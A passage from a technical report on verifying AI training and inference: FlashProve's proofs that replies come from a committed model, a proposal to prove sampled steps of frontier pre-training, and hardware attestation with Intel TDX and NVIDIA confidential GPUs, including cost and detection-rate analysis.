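An auditor who suspects that the trainer used a particular patient record can include it in the test, because models often have an unusually low loss on text they have memorised. The result is at best a hint, since a record full of standard phrases may have a low loss even if the model was not trained on it, and a model may not memorise a record it was trained on. ZkAudit's copyright audit can show whether the record was used because it searches the committed dataset, but it requires a proof of every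 training step.

### FlashProve: proving a reply

A company that passes an audit could still serve its customers a cheaper model, and services that route requests between models have an incentive to do the same. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presents FlashProve, a research prototype for detecting such a substitution. The provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the paper on 2 November 2026 with collaborators from several universities and companies.

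The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so about 17 billion parameters are active per token. The test used an integer version with 4-bit weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements for one H100, a data-centre GPU:

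| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second |
| Commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Download for the customer | 6.5 MB once, plus 18.78 MB per request of 1,024 tokens |
| Verification per request | 17 s with 24 processor threads, 21 s with one |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times as much across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

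vLLM is a widely used program for running language models. The baseline was vLLM's speed at processing existing text, as Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, explains. Writing new text usually takes more GPU time per token, because the model has to produce the tokens one after another. Compared with the whole job of serving a reply, the overhead would therefore probably be lower than 72.

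At 110 tokens per second, the prover needs about 9 seconds of GPU time for a 1,024-token request, so checking a proof can take longer than making it. But the customer can check it without a GPU or the weights, and one processor thread is almost as fast as 24.

FlashProve can check a reply in one forward pass because the reply already exists. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reply is "Paris", followed by a full stop. When a transformer processes the whole text at once, it computes scores for the next token at every position. The proof shows that "Paris" had the highest score after "is" and that the full stop had the highest score after "Paris". The main benchmark checked only one token of each reply, but Ticong reports that checking all of them did not measurably change the speed. A customer must check that the proof covers every token, because the provider could have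 changed any token the proof leaves out.

### When an honest reply fails

This check requires the model to choose the highest-scoring token every time, whereas most chatbots add some randomness. It also applies to the integer version of the model. Anthropic's team compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's choices, and none matched at every position. Small rounding differences are enough to cause this. If the two versions agreed on 99 percent of tokens, a 500-token reply would match in full less than 1 percent of the time.

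A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself. FlashProve also has a looser rule that accepts tokens with somewhat lower scores, within limits that the customer has to examine. Under this rule, the proof no longer shows how the provider generated the text. A different model could have generated it, as long as the committed model gives each token a high enough score.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. Real conversations are often far longer. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights, a risk that this version does not address.

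### How fast inference proofs have become

FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's figure, cited by Infobae. That is more than 5,000 times slower per token than FlashProve, although the hardware may have differed.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves all the tokens of a reply for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The company Attestable reports speeds close to FlashProve's for the model Gemma 4 31B. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls its results preliminary and does not name its proof system. Attestable has not published its code either, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

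| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 17 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 | 0.16 to 0.65 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | not reported |

The models differ too much for a ranking. Gailly and colleagues can also spread the work over several machines, which raises throughput to about 31 tokens per second.

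In the preprint *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims to remove the restriction to integers and deterministic replies. The preprint describes proofs for ordinary floating-point serving with random sampling, in which even the provider's instructions to the model stay secret. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song also lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for this version as still open, so it is too early to treat this as a solution.

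*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts weaker guarantees in return for speed. The provider commits to a record of the computation and opens only randomly chosen parts of it, which reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds on models such as Llama-2-7B. This check can miss an error that affects only a small part of the record, whereas a full proof would detect it.

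### From training data to a reply

An inference proof could connect a proof of training to the model that customers use. Ticong points out that a customer has to get the model's commitment from a trusted source, because a dishonest provider could hand out the commitment to a cheap model and then give a valid proof for every reply. A proof of training ends with a commitment to the trained weights. If the inference proofs use that commitment, the customer knows that the reply came from the model that the stated training produced.

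In practice, the two commitments will probably differ. Developers train at higher precision than the 4-bit integers in FlashProve's test, and the two proof systems may use different commitment schemes. A complete chain would therefore need three proofs:

1. The weights in commitment c_M result from training on the data in commitment c_D.
2. The weights in commitment c_Q are those in c_M, rounded to 4 bits.
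3. The reply comes from the weights in c_Q.

The rounding proof needs only simple arithmetic. For example, the trained weight of 1.6 from the one-weight model is stored as 16 at a scale of 10. If one unit of the 4-bit format stands for 5, the rounded weight is 3, because 16 = 5 × 3 + 1. The prover shows that this equation holds and that the remainder lies between −2 and 2. It must do this for every weight, but only once per model.

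Without the rounding proof, a developer could train one model honestly and serve another. FlashProve's test, for example, used a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had published, according to Infobae. A proof based on that version doesn't show that the third party converted Meta's weights correctly.

An evaluation such as zkLLMPoT's can avoid this step if the auditor tests the rounded model, because the evaluation and the inference proofs can then share the commitment c_Q. Testing the rounded model is also better for customers, since rounding can change a model's answers.

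### Why 72 times would not hold for training

FlashProve's overhead, about 72 to 94 times the GPU time of the computation being proved, can't be applied to training because it relies on weights that never change. The 39 minutes for the commitment are negligible when the provider spreads them over 16 million requests. In training, every step produces new weights, and committing to them at the same speed after each of 100,000 steps would take more than seven years on one GPU.

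Precision is another obstacle. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and most training updates are far too small to move it from one value to the next. The prover would need more precise weights and gradients. In ZkAudit, three extra bits made proving almost seven times slower. Systems that split numbers into digits, as VeriLoRA does for softmax, can keep their tables smaller.

A training proof also has to cover the backward pass and the optimiser. Ordinary training includes both, so they do not automatically raise the ratio of proving time to ordinary training time. However, the optimiser's square roots and divisions take little time on a GPU and much more in a proof. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, but a large training batch contains enough different tokens to update nearly all the weights. The prover would also have to link each step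 to the next and tie every batch to the committed dataset, which FlashProve does not need to do for a reply.

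## Pre-training at frontier scale: a proposal to prove sampled steps

Pre-training, in which a language model learns from vast amounts of general text, can occupy thousands of GPUs for months. Researchers initially considered it infeasible to prove such a run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) judged that zero-knowledge techniques could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. He proposed monitoring the chips instead. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, and the developer would keep records that let an inspector check which training run had produced the snapshot. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could amass a large untracked stock of chips.

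Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a zero-knowledge proof needs 500,000 times as much computation as the work it covers. They also objected that existing systems reveal the model's architecture. A proposal from June 2026 tries to avoid both problems by proving only a random sample of the training steps and hiding the architecture.

### Where the factor of 500,000 comes from

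The estimate comes from a calculation in a footnote. zkLLM, an early proof system for language models, took 803 seconds to prove an inference with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU. Baker and colleagues assumed that each proof covers one token. In ordinary use, the same model on the same type of GPU processed 668 tokens per second, or about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds.

The factor therefore describes inference, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as an overhead for training. The 803 seconds are plausible, since Anchuri and colleagues measured 388 seconds with a model about half the size. But the factor also depends heavily on the assumption of one token per proof, and a forward pass can process a whole text at once, as in FlashProve. If zkLLM's proof covered a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the factor would fall to about 260.

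Even that would be far too expensive for a frontier run. If the training cost $100 million, proofs at 260 times the cost of the computation would add $26 billion.

### Committing to the run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer record the entire run as hashes, which takes little computation, and prove only the parts that an auditor later picks at random. Their worked example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers.

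Before training, the developer publishes a single hash:

h = H(H(specification), R(dataset), R(W₀))

H is a hash function, R is the top hash of a Merkle tree and W₀ stands for the initial weights. The specification describes one training step completely, including every operation, the number formats, the optimiser, the random seeds and the order in which the GPUs add numbers.

At every step, the GPUs hash six arrays per layer: the layer's input, output, queries, keys, values and attention output. The developer publishes these 756 hashes and links them to those of the previous step, so it can't change an early hash without changing all the later ones. A separate device records hashes of the traffic on the cables between servers.

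The developer must also keep the weights, because a hash of them is useless as evidence without them. One copy takes 810 GB, and under the proposal the developer keeps copies from the last 100 steps, which take 81 TB. That total excludes the running averages of an optimiser such as Adam. If the auditor may pick any step of a 100,000-step run, the developer needs a thousand times as much storage or has to recreate old steps from saved checkpoints.

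A random seed determines which parts the auditor checks. The auditor commits to this seed before training and reveals it only after signing the end of the hash chain. A developer who knew the seed earlier could confine its cheating to the parts the auditor would not check.

### Why the GPUs must add in a fixed order

For an audit, the developer reruns the chosen step and supplies the numbers that were hashed. A difference of a single bit changes a hash, so the rerun must match the original exactly, which GPUs don't normally guarantee. GPUs add up products in FP32, a 32-bit floating-point format that keeps 24 binary digits, so the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again because the exact result doesn't fit, and adding another 1 still gives 16,777,216. But if the GPU adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 16,777,216 + 2 = 16,777,218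 does fit. On a GPU, the order depends on which threads finish first.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much a fixed order slows training, using a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs. Each step took 1.6 percent longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent longer with 4,096 and 8.2 percent longer with 8,192. The slowdown comes mostly from the backward pass through attention and would probably keep growing with longer sequences.

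The test avoided a problem that arises with larger models. Developers of such models usually split each layer's matrices across the GPUs of a server, which must then add up their partial results at every layer. For large messages, the fast method of doing this is not deterministic, and the better of two deterministic methods loses 64 percent of the bandwidth. Using it could add 6 to 10 percent to the time per step. A custom program might avoid most of the loss, but nobody has tested one in a full training run. The proposal's headline overhead of 2 to 10 percent does not include this added time.

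Deterministic training at frontier scale is possible on other hardware. Baker and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own chips.

Chips also make occasional errors that nobody notices, and a run of this size might contain 100 to 1,000 of them. An honest developer could fail an audit because the auditor picked an affected number, and a dishonest one could blame a deliberate change on the hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list how to tell hardware errors from deliberate changes as an open problem.

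### Floating-point arithmetic inside a proof

The training proofs described so far convert the network to whole-number arithmetic. This proposal instead aims to prove the calculation the GPUs actually performed. It uses a zkVM, a proof system that proves the execution of an ordinary compiled program. Running a whole training step inside a zkVM would be far too slow, so the GPUs do the calculation outside it, and a program inside it, called the checker, tests selected results. For common operations, the checker uses precompiles, which are specialized circuits built into the zkVM.

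The circuit for multiplication splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a whole number. BF16, the 16-bit format for weights and activations, gives the whole number eight binary digits, so 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷ and 2.75 is 176 × 2⁻⁶. The circuit multiplies the whole numbers and adds the exponents, which gives 33,792 × 2⁻¹³ = 4.125. These steps involve only integers, so a finite field can handle them exactly. The circuit then adds the product to a running sum and applies FP32's rounding rule. One multiplication with its addition takes an estimated 90 constraints, the equations that a valid proof must satisfy.

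Rounding rules out the shortcuts for checking matrix products. To check that A × B = C, Freivalds' check compares A × (B × v) with C × v for a random vector v. In floating-point arithmetic, the two sides round at different points, so even a correctly computed product would fail. Sumcheck has the same problem. The checker therefore recomputes individual entries of the result. In the 405-billion-parameter model, one entry of a query matrix is a sum of 16,384 products, which takes about 1.5 million constraints. By default, the auditor samples 4,605 entries from each matrix product.

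Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full training step on 2,048 tokens requires 26 trillion constraints. At their assumed speed of a million constraints per second per GPU, the proof takes seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs about $14,000, which is affordable only because the proposal proves very few steps. By a rough count, the training step itself would take a single H100 about 12 seconds, so the proof would need some two million times as much GPU time as the step. This is worse than the factor of 500,000.

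Frontier developers also use much larger batches, often with millions of tokens. Each entry in the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over all tokens in the batch, so the same formula gives nearly 60 times as many constraints for a batch of 4 million tokens. The ordinary step would take about 2,000 times as long, which would reduce the overhead to a factor of about 60,000. To avoid the extra constraints, the auditor would have to sample parts of the batch as well.

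### Three kinds of proof

The genesis proof covers the first step. After the developer has published its commitments, the auditor picks random records from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step, starting from the initial weights, and proves the result. The developer could not have prepared this result in advance, so the proof ties the commitments to a program that really runs. But it doesn't show where the initial weights came from, so a developer could still start from stolen ones.

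Step proofs cover whatever the auditor picks during or after the run. For one entry of a query matrix, the checker does the following:

1. It uses a Merkle path to confirm that the row of inputs belongs to the committed input of the layer.
2. It confirms in the same way that the column of weights belongs to the committed weights.
3. It repeats the 16,384 multiplications and additions in the specified order.
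4. It confirms that the result is the committed output entry.
5. If the output travelled between servers, it confirms that the network recorder's hash covers the same number.

Checking one operation this way takes about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs and costs $12. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 such checks, 600 larger ones covering one to six layers, and ten proofs of whole steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or 0.3 percent of a $100 million training budget.

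The third kind enforces a limit that the developer publishes before training, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total and checks that the total stays below the limit. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk. A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 10¹⁹ operations for a step on 4 million tokens, so it would reach the threshold after roughly a million steps. Other limits could rule out a reinforcement-learning phase or cap the share of data that a public classifier flags.

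Sampling works well for limits on computation, because a developer that exceeds them by a wide margin leaves many traces. If it trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of the batches contain records from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks find one with 99 percent probability. If it uses only 10 percent more data than declared, finding one with the same probability takes 49 checks. A model larger than declared has weight matrices of the wrong shape, and the network recorder would capture extra steps. Such an audit might cost only $15,000 to $25,000. But it can't detect training on a cluster the auditor doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task.

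### How the specification stays private

The checker is a public interpreter that reads the hidden specification, checks it against the published hash and calls the right precompile for each operation. The same program therefore works for any model. The auditor still learns the number of layers, the number of steps and the approximate size of the model.

The published hash covers a specification that includes the developer's random seeds. If the seeds are long and secret, they stop an auditor from guessing the architecture and checking the guess against the hash, which contains no separate random string for that purpose. But an auditor who can't see the seeds also can't tell whether the developer tried many and kept a convenient one.

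### Measurements and projections

Of the main figures in the proposal, only the cost of a fixed order comes from a measurement of training:

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of addition | 1.6–8.2% of training time | Measured with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projection for optimised code; a simpler version would add 1.6–3.3% |
| Total for the developer | About 2–10% | Sum of the above, applied to 405 billion parameters |
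| Proof of a whole step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Size of the combined proof | 200 KB | Projection |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | 36 months | Projection |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic and that a multiplication might take 50 to 150 constraints. Some of their arithmetic also needs correcting. They write that proving a step by sampling entries takes about 82,000 times less work than checking every entry. The work of checking every entry is 405 billion weights times 2,048 tokens, three matrix products and 90 constraints, which is only about 8,500 times the work of the sampled proof.

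The 36-month timeline would end in mid-2029 and would depend on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, still lists evidence about training processes as a direction for future research.

The design also covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In mixture-of-experts models, the developer would have to commit to which sub-networks process each token, and the checker would have to confirm that choice. In reinforcement learning, the model generates part of its own training data, so the developer would have to prove that the committed model produced that data.

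### What 4,605 samples catch

If a developer falsifies a fraction f of the entries in a matrix, k random samples all miss the false entries with probability (1 − f)^k. A query matrix for 2,048 tokens has about 34 million entries, so 4,605 samples give these results:

| Share of false entries | Number of false entries | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 335,544 | All but about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 33,554 | 99% |
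| 0.01% | 3,355 | 37% |
| One in a million | 34 | 0.5% |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the chance of missing a deviation of at least 1 percent at 10⁻²⁰ and note that smaller deviations need more samples. To detect one false entry in a million with the same certainty, the auditor would need 46 million samples, more than the matrix has entries. Attention outputs get weaker protection because each one takes more work to recompute. The auditor samples only 500 of them and so misses a 1 percent deviation about 0.7 percent of the time.

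A few dozen wrong activations in one step would hardly change the finished model, but false weights matter more because they persist into later steps. The proof also has to sample the weight update, because checking one square root and one division for each of the 405 billion weights would take about 160 trillion constraints, six times the estimate for the entire step. If a developer rewrote one row of a matrix with 16,384 rows, 4,605 samples would have only about a one-in-four chance of hitting that row.

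The auditor also has to sample the right step, and 1,000 samples out of 100,000 steps have a 1 percent chance of including a single false one. If the developer falsified 0.01 percent of the entries in one matrix at that step, the chance of catching it is below 0.4 percent, even if the auditor samples that matrix. The audit is much better at catching sustained cheating. If 1 percent of all steps are false, the chance that 1,000 samples include none of them is only about 4 in 100,000.

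These figures assume many more sampled steps than the $326,000 budget would cover if whole steps were proved. A sample of ten whole steps would include one of those false steps less than 10 percent of the time. For a general audit, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the worst case at 500 to 1,000 random challenges, which would cost $7 million to $14 million. The upper figure is 14 percent of the training budget, in addition to the slowdown during training.

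### Why the hash chain doesn't close the gap

Each step must start from the weights the previous step produced, but a false step does not invalidate the proofs of later steps. In the one-weight model y = wx, training on x = 3 with a target of 5 moved the weight from 1 to 1.6. Suppose the developer commits to a weight of 5 instead of 1.6. In the next step on the same example, the model predicts 15, which gives an error of 10 and a gradient of 30. At a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2, which is correct for a step that starts from 5. The proofs of this step and all later ones would be valid, even though the training continued from a false weight. Only a check of the step from 1 to 5 would reveal the false step.

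The chain stops the developer from rewriting the record after learning which steps the auditor will check, but it can't show that the record was true when it was written. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this in their security analysis, where they call the method "detection-grade" and state that a single bad step goes undetected unless the auditor samples it.

The proposal's main text also refers to the PCP theorem, a result in complexity theory that lets a verifier check a long proof by reading a few random positions. But the theorem requires the prover to write the proof in a redundant form, so that any error affects a large share of the positions. Sumcheck uses polynomials to spread errors in a similar way. In the earlier example, changing one corner of the matrix from 50 to 51 also changed the value at the random point from 100 to 106. Plain hashes of the tensors don't spread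 errors like this, so the auditor has to sample the false entry itself. The proposal mentions recent theoretical work on a version of sumcheck that tolerates small rounding errors. If it can be made to work here, it would help catch false entries in the sampled steps, but not errors in the unsampled ones.

Recursive composition could cover every step, but proving 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. A cheaper option would be to open a few random weights at every step and check that they moved by no more than the optimiser allows. This would expose a developer who swapped in an entirely different model at one step, but not one who made small changes.

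### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

*zkDL* and Kaizen both provide zero-knowledge proofs that cover the backward pass of networks with 10 million parameters, and Liao and colleagues timed proofs of LoRA steps on models with up to 13 billion. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats systems that prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the update as an existing class. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write in their overview of open problems that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the backward pass) with at least a million parameters, which is wrong if taken literally.

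The detailed description of the problem makes the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. This is consistent with the published systems, which use fixed-point arithmetic. The milestone is a proof for a transformer with at least a million parameters, with gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it the riskiest part of their plan because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

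The earlier systems show that a proof can handle the operations of a backward pass, which makes such an obstacle less likely. But zkDL and Kaizen rely on sumcheck for their speed, and the proposal can't use sumcheck unless it can be made to work on rounded numbers.

### The network recorder

If a developer proved every step of M = L(D, s), it would not matter which machines had done the work. But a sampled proof needs outside evidence, because without it the developer could publish consistent hashes for a calculation that has little to do with what its cluster is doing. Verifying a limit on total computation needs outside evidence even if every step is proved, because a proof of a declared run cannot rule out extra training on the same machines.

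In the stronger version of the proposal, the auditor attaches its own device to the cables between servers to copy and hash the traffic. In the weaker version, a network card with its own processor does this and signs the hashes. The weaker version is a form of hardware attestation, so the auditor has to trust the card's manufacturer.

The auditor's own device hashes the traffic with a secret key so that the auditor can't test guesses about the contents. The developer must trust the device not to reveal the key or the traffic, and the auditor must trust it not to collude with the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues exclude both tampering and collusion from their security analysis.

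The device also has to keep up with at least 400 gigabits per second, and no open, formally verified design for this exists yet. Matching its hashes to the developer's is also an unsolved problem, because GPUs often exchange partial sums and the message format changes with the software's settings. Baker and colleagues add that a recorder can't use encrypted traffic without the key. They expect that recording all communication between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips.

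The recorder cannot monitor connections between GPUs inside one server. The proposed remedy is trusted execution on the GPUs themselves, but current versions lack the necessary interface and speed. The most complete form of the proposal would therefore rely on the chipmaker, a dependence it was meant to avoid.

### Running the sampled steps again

The auditor could also check a sampled step by repeating it. This takes about as much computation as the original step, while proving the step takes tens of thousands or millions of times as much. If the developer and the auditor each repeated 1,000 of 100,000 steps, they would add about 2 percent to the run's computation. They could compare every number rather than 4,605 per matrix, so they would detect even one false entry in a repeated step. A single false step would still have a 99 percent chance of going undetected, because the auditor would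 repeat only 1 percent of the steps.

Repeating a step requires the actual weights and data, which the developer wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides physically secure. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the checking inside the developer's own facility, in an isolated environment with no uncontrolled connection to the outside:

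1. The auditor sends the hashes it wants to check through a one-way link.
2. The developer supplies the data behind those hashes.
3. A computer belonging to each side repeats the work and tests whether it obeys the agreed rules.
4. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

Both sides have to trust the room, the guards and some simple optical parts, but not each other's chips. The optical parts copy signals or let them pass in only one direction, and inspectors can examine them. Cankaya considers this more realistic than a processor that two rival states both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing its chemical doping, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A dishonest computer could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing, so the two sides would have to limit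 how often the computers may disagree.

This method also needs deterministic training, because the repeated calculation must match the original. If the auditor uses the same type of GPU as the developer, a backdoor in that chip could affect both results. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that gets identical results from several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of operations and using FP32. This reduces dependence on any one type of chip, but not on Nvidia. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer convert its code for other hardware, which would give approximate matches in many cases. Emulating the original chip would avoid the mismatch, but one of their interviewees estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

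MIRI's design relies mainly on repeating computations, with a possible switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature and become the better choice. The design is still a draft, and its target of keeping the equipment below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware is a requirement, not a measurement. One advantage of a proof is that people who never had access to the room could check it. Switching later would take more than new software, because MIRI's recorders monitor the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, while the June proposal needs a record of the traffic between them.

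## Hardware attestation of a training run and its dependence on chip vendors

A developer who trains inside a trusted execution environment gives the verifier a report signed by the hardware instead of a zero-knowledge proof. To rely on the report, the verifier must trust the chip vendors and anyone who can open the machines.

The example here is a server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) isolates a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends this protection to the GPUs.

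### From the factory to a signed report

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware ever has access to this key. The Intel processor has keys of its own, and both companies issue certificates for their chips.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it, a process called secure boot, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains.
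3. The processor starts the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's own operating system never has. It also hashes the software it loads, which gives the measurement.
4. Each GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, note that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection to the processor only after this evidence passes the check.
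5. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number and the measurement, so the developer can't reuse an old report.
6. The verifier traces each signature back to Intel's or NVIDIA's root certificate and compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA publishes these values for its firmware and runs a service that makes the comparison.
7. If everything matches, a key service sends the virtual machine the keys to decrypt the data and the initial weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls this service a key broker.

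The verifier can also have another company do the checks. The cloud provider Corvex (2026) uses Intel's attestation service to check both the processors and the GPUs in its B200 servers.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. That is enough for a customer checking that a machine is safe before sending it a secret. But a verifier of a training run needs a second report at the end, because the final weights don't exist at startup.

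### What the launch measurement covers

The processor measures only the first piece of software directly. That piece hashes the next one before starting it, and so on up to the training program. Each new hash goes into a register by the rule

new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece)

Changing any piece or the order of the pieces changes the final value. Software can add to the register but can't reset it while the virtual machine is running.

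The final value is useful only to a verifier who knows which program it belongs to. The verifier therefore needs the source code and a build process that produces exactly the same file every time. A developer who wants to keep the training procedure secret could show the code to an auditor, who would build it and publish the expected value. Everyone else would then have to trust the auditor's reading of the code.

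The launch measurement doesn't cover the training data. In the one-weight model, training on x = 3 with a target of 5 moved the weight from 1 to 1.6. If the file contained a target of 6 instead, the same program would produce a weight of 1.9, but the launch measurement would be identical.

Whether the measurement covers the loss function depends on how the developer wrote the program. Suppose the loss is the prediction error plus k times a second term that rewards the model for recommending the developer's products. If k = 0 is written into the code, changing k changes the measurement. But training programs often read such settings from a separate file, and then the measurement is the same for k = 0 and k = 5. A launch report can't include the final training loss, because the report is produced before training starts.

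### A worked report that covers the data

To support a claim about data, the measured program must hash the records it reads and include the result in a signed report. Ansari describes hashes of training data only as part of a proposed design, in which a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors the AI chip. But a program can do something similar on existing processors, because a TDX report has a 64-byte field that the program can fill with any value. The program writes a statement about the run and puts its hash in this field, and the processor signs the whole report.

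The report below is an example for the one-weight model. Its hashes are invented, and it doesn't use a vendor's format. The developer would hand over the statement with the signed report.

| Field | Value | Who supplies it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 4f19… | Verifier | The report is new |
| Firmware version | Current | Processor | The processor has the latest security fixes |
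| Debug mode | Off | Processor | The operator can't inspect the virtual machine with debugging tools |
| Launch measurement | b83c… | Processor | The expected program started |
| GPU reports | Eight, with hash 60ad… | GPUs, collected by the program | The GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode |
| Settings | Rate 0.1, one step, k = 0 | Program | The run used the stated procedure |
| Initial weight | 1, with hash 0d5b… | Program | The run didn't start from a copied model |
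| Data commitment c_D | e217… | Program | The run used the committed record, x = 3 with a target of 5 |
| Final loss | 0.02 | Program | The new weight predicts 4.8, an error of −0.2 |
| Model commitment c_M | 91f4… | Program | The result was the committed weight, 1.6 |
| Hash of the statement | d70a… | Program | Nobody has changed the program's entries since |
| Signature | Valid | Processor | A key that Intel certified signed the report |

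The processor signs the program's entries without checking them. A ten-line program could write the same data commitment and final weights without training anything, and the processor would sign those too. Only the launch measurement would differ. The verifier can therefore trust the data commitment only after someone has read the measured program and confirmed that it hashes the data it trains on.

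With such a program, the report supports the same claim as a proof of training, that M = L(D, s). Like a proof, it doesn't show where the data came from. The commitments need the random strings r_D and r_M here too.

The disks are outside the protected area, so the developer could swap the dataset after the program has hashed it. The program must therefore check each record against the committed hash as it loads the record into protected memory. A run that lasts weeks will also crash and resume from saved weights, so the program must authenticate these files and recognise outdated ones to stop the developer from replacing the weights halfway through. The chips won't catch errors in these checks, because NVIDIA's description of its architecture excludes application flaws and the security of storage outside the enclave.

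A training run on many servers needs an attestation report from each one. A run on 16,000 GPUs, with eight per server, needs 2,000 reports, and the servers must also authenticate one another before exchanging gradients. Otherwise, a server outside the protected group could train the model on undeclared data while the other 1,999 reports remained valid.

### How much slower is attested training?

Asad and Grunseid measured training on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without protection. They used the same machine and the same disk for both runs:

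| Model | Number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, dense | BF16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, dense | FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts | Not stated separately | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The arithmetic on the GPUs hardly slows down. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, which exchange partial results throughout each training step. In their summary, they report a training slowdown of 10 to 13 percent but leave out the result for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format.

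Encrypted traffic can't fully explain the FP8 result. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption reduced the speed of a common type of exchange from 185 to 156 GB per second. Even a step that consisted entirely of such exchanges would therefore take only 19 percent longer, which is less than the 24 percent slowdown with FP8. Small messages may account for some of the rest, because their delay rises from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Each piece of work that the processor submits to a GPU also takes at least 12 microseconds longer.

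These measurements come from one server, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. The measurements are still a better guide to training than the smaller overheads in marketing. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but its benchmarks are for inference, where Asad and Grunseid also found a slowdown of only 1 to 3 percent in well-configured systems.

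Training across several servers would probably slow down more. GPUs normally exchange data with a network card directly, but B200s can't do this in confidential mode. The data has to pass through the processor's memory at both ends, over an encrypted connection that reaches about 10 GB per second for each GPU.

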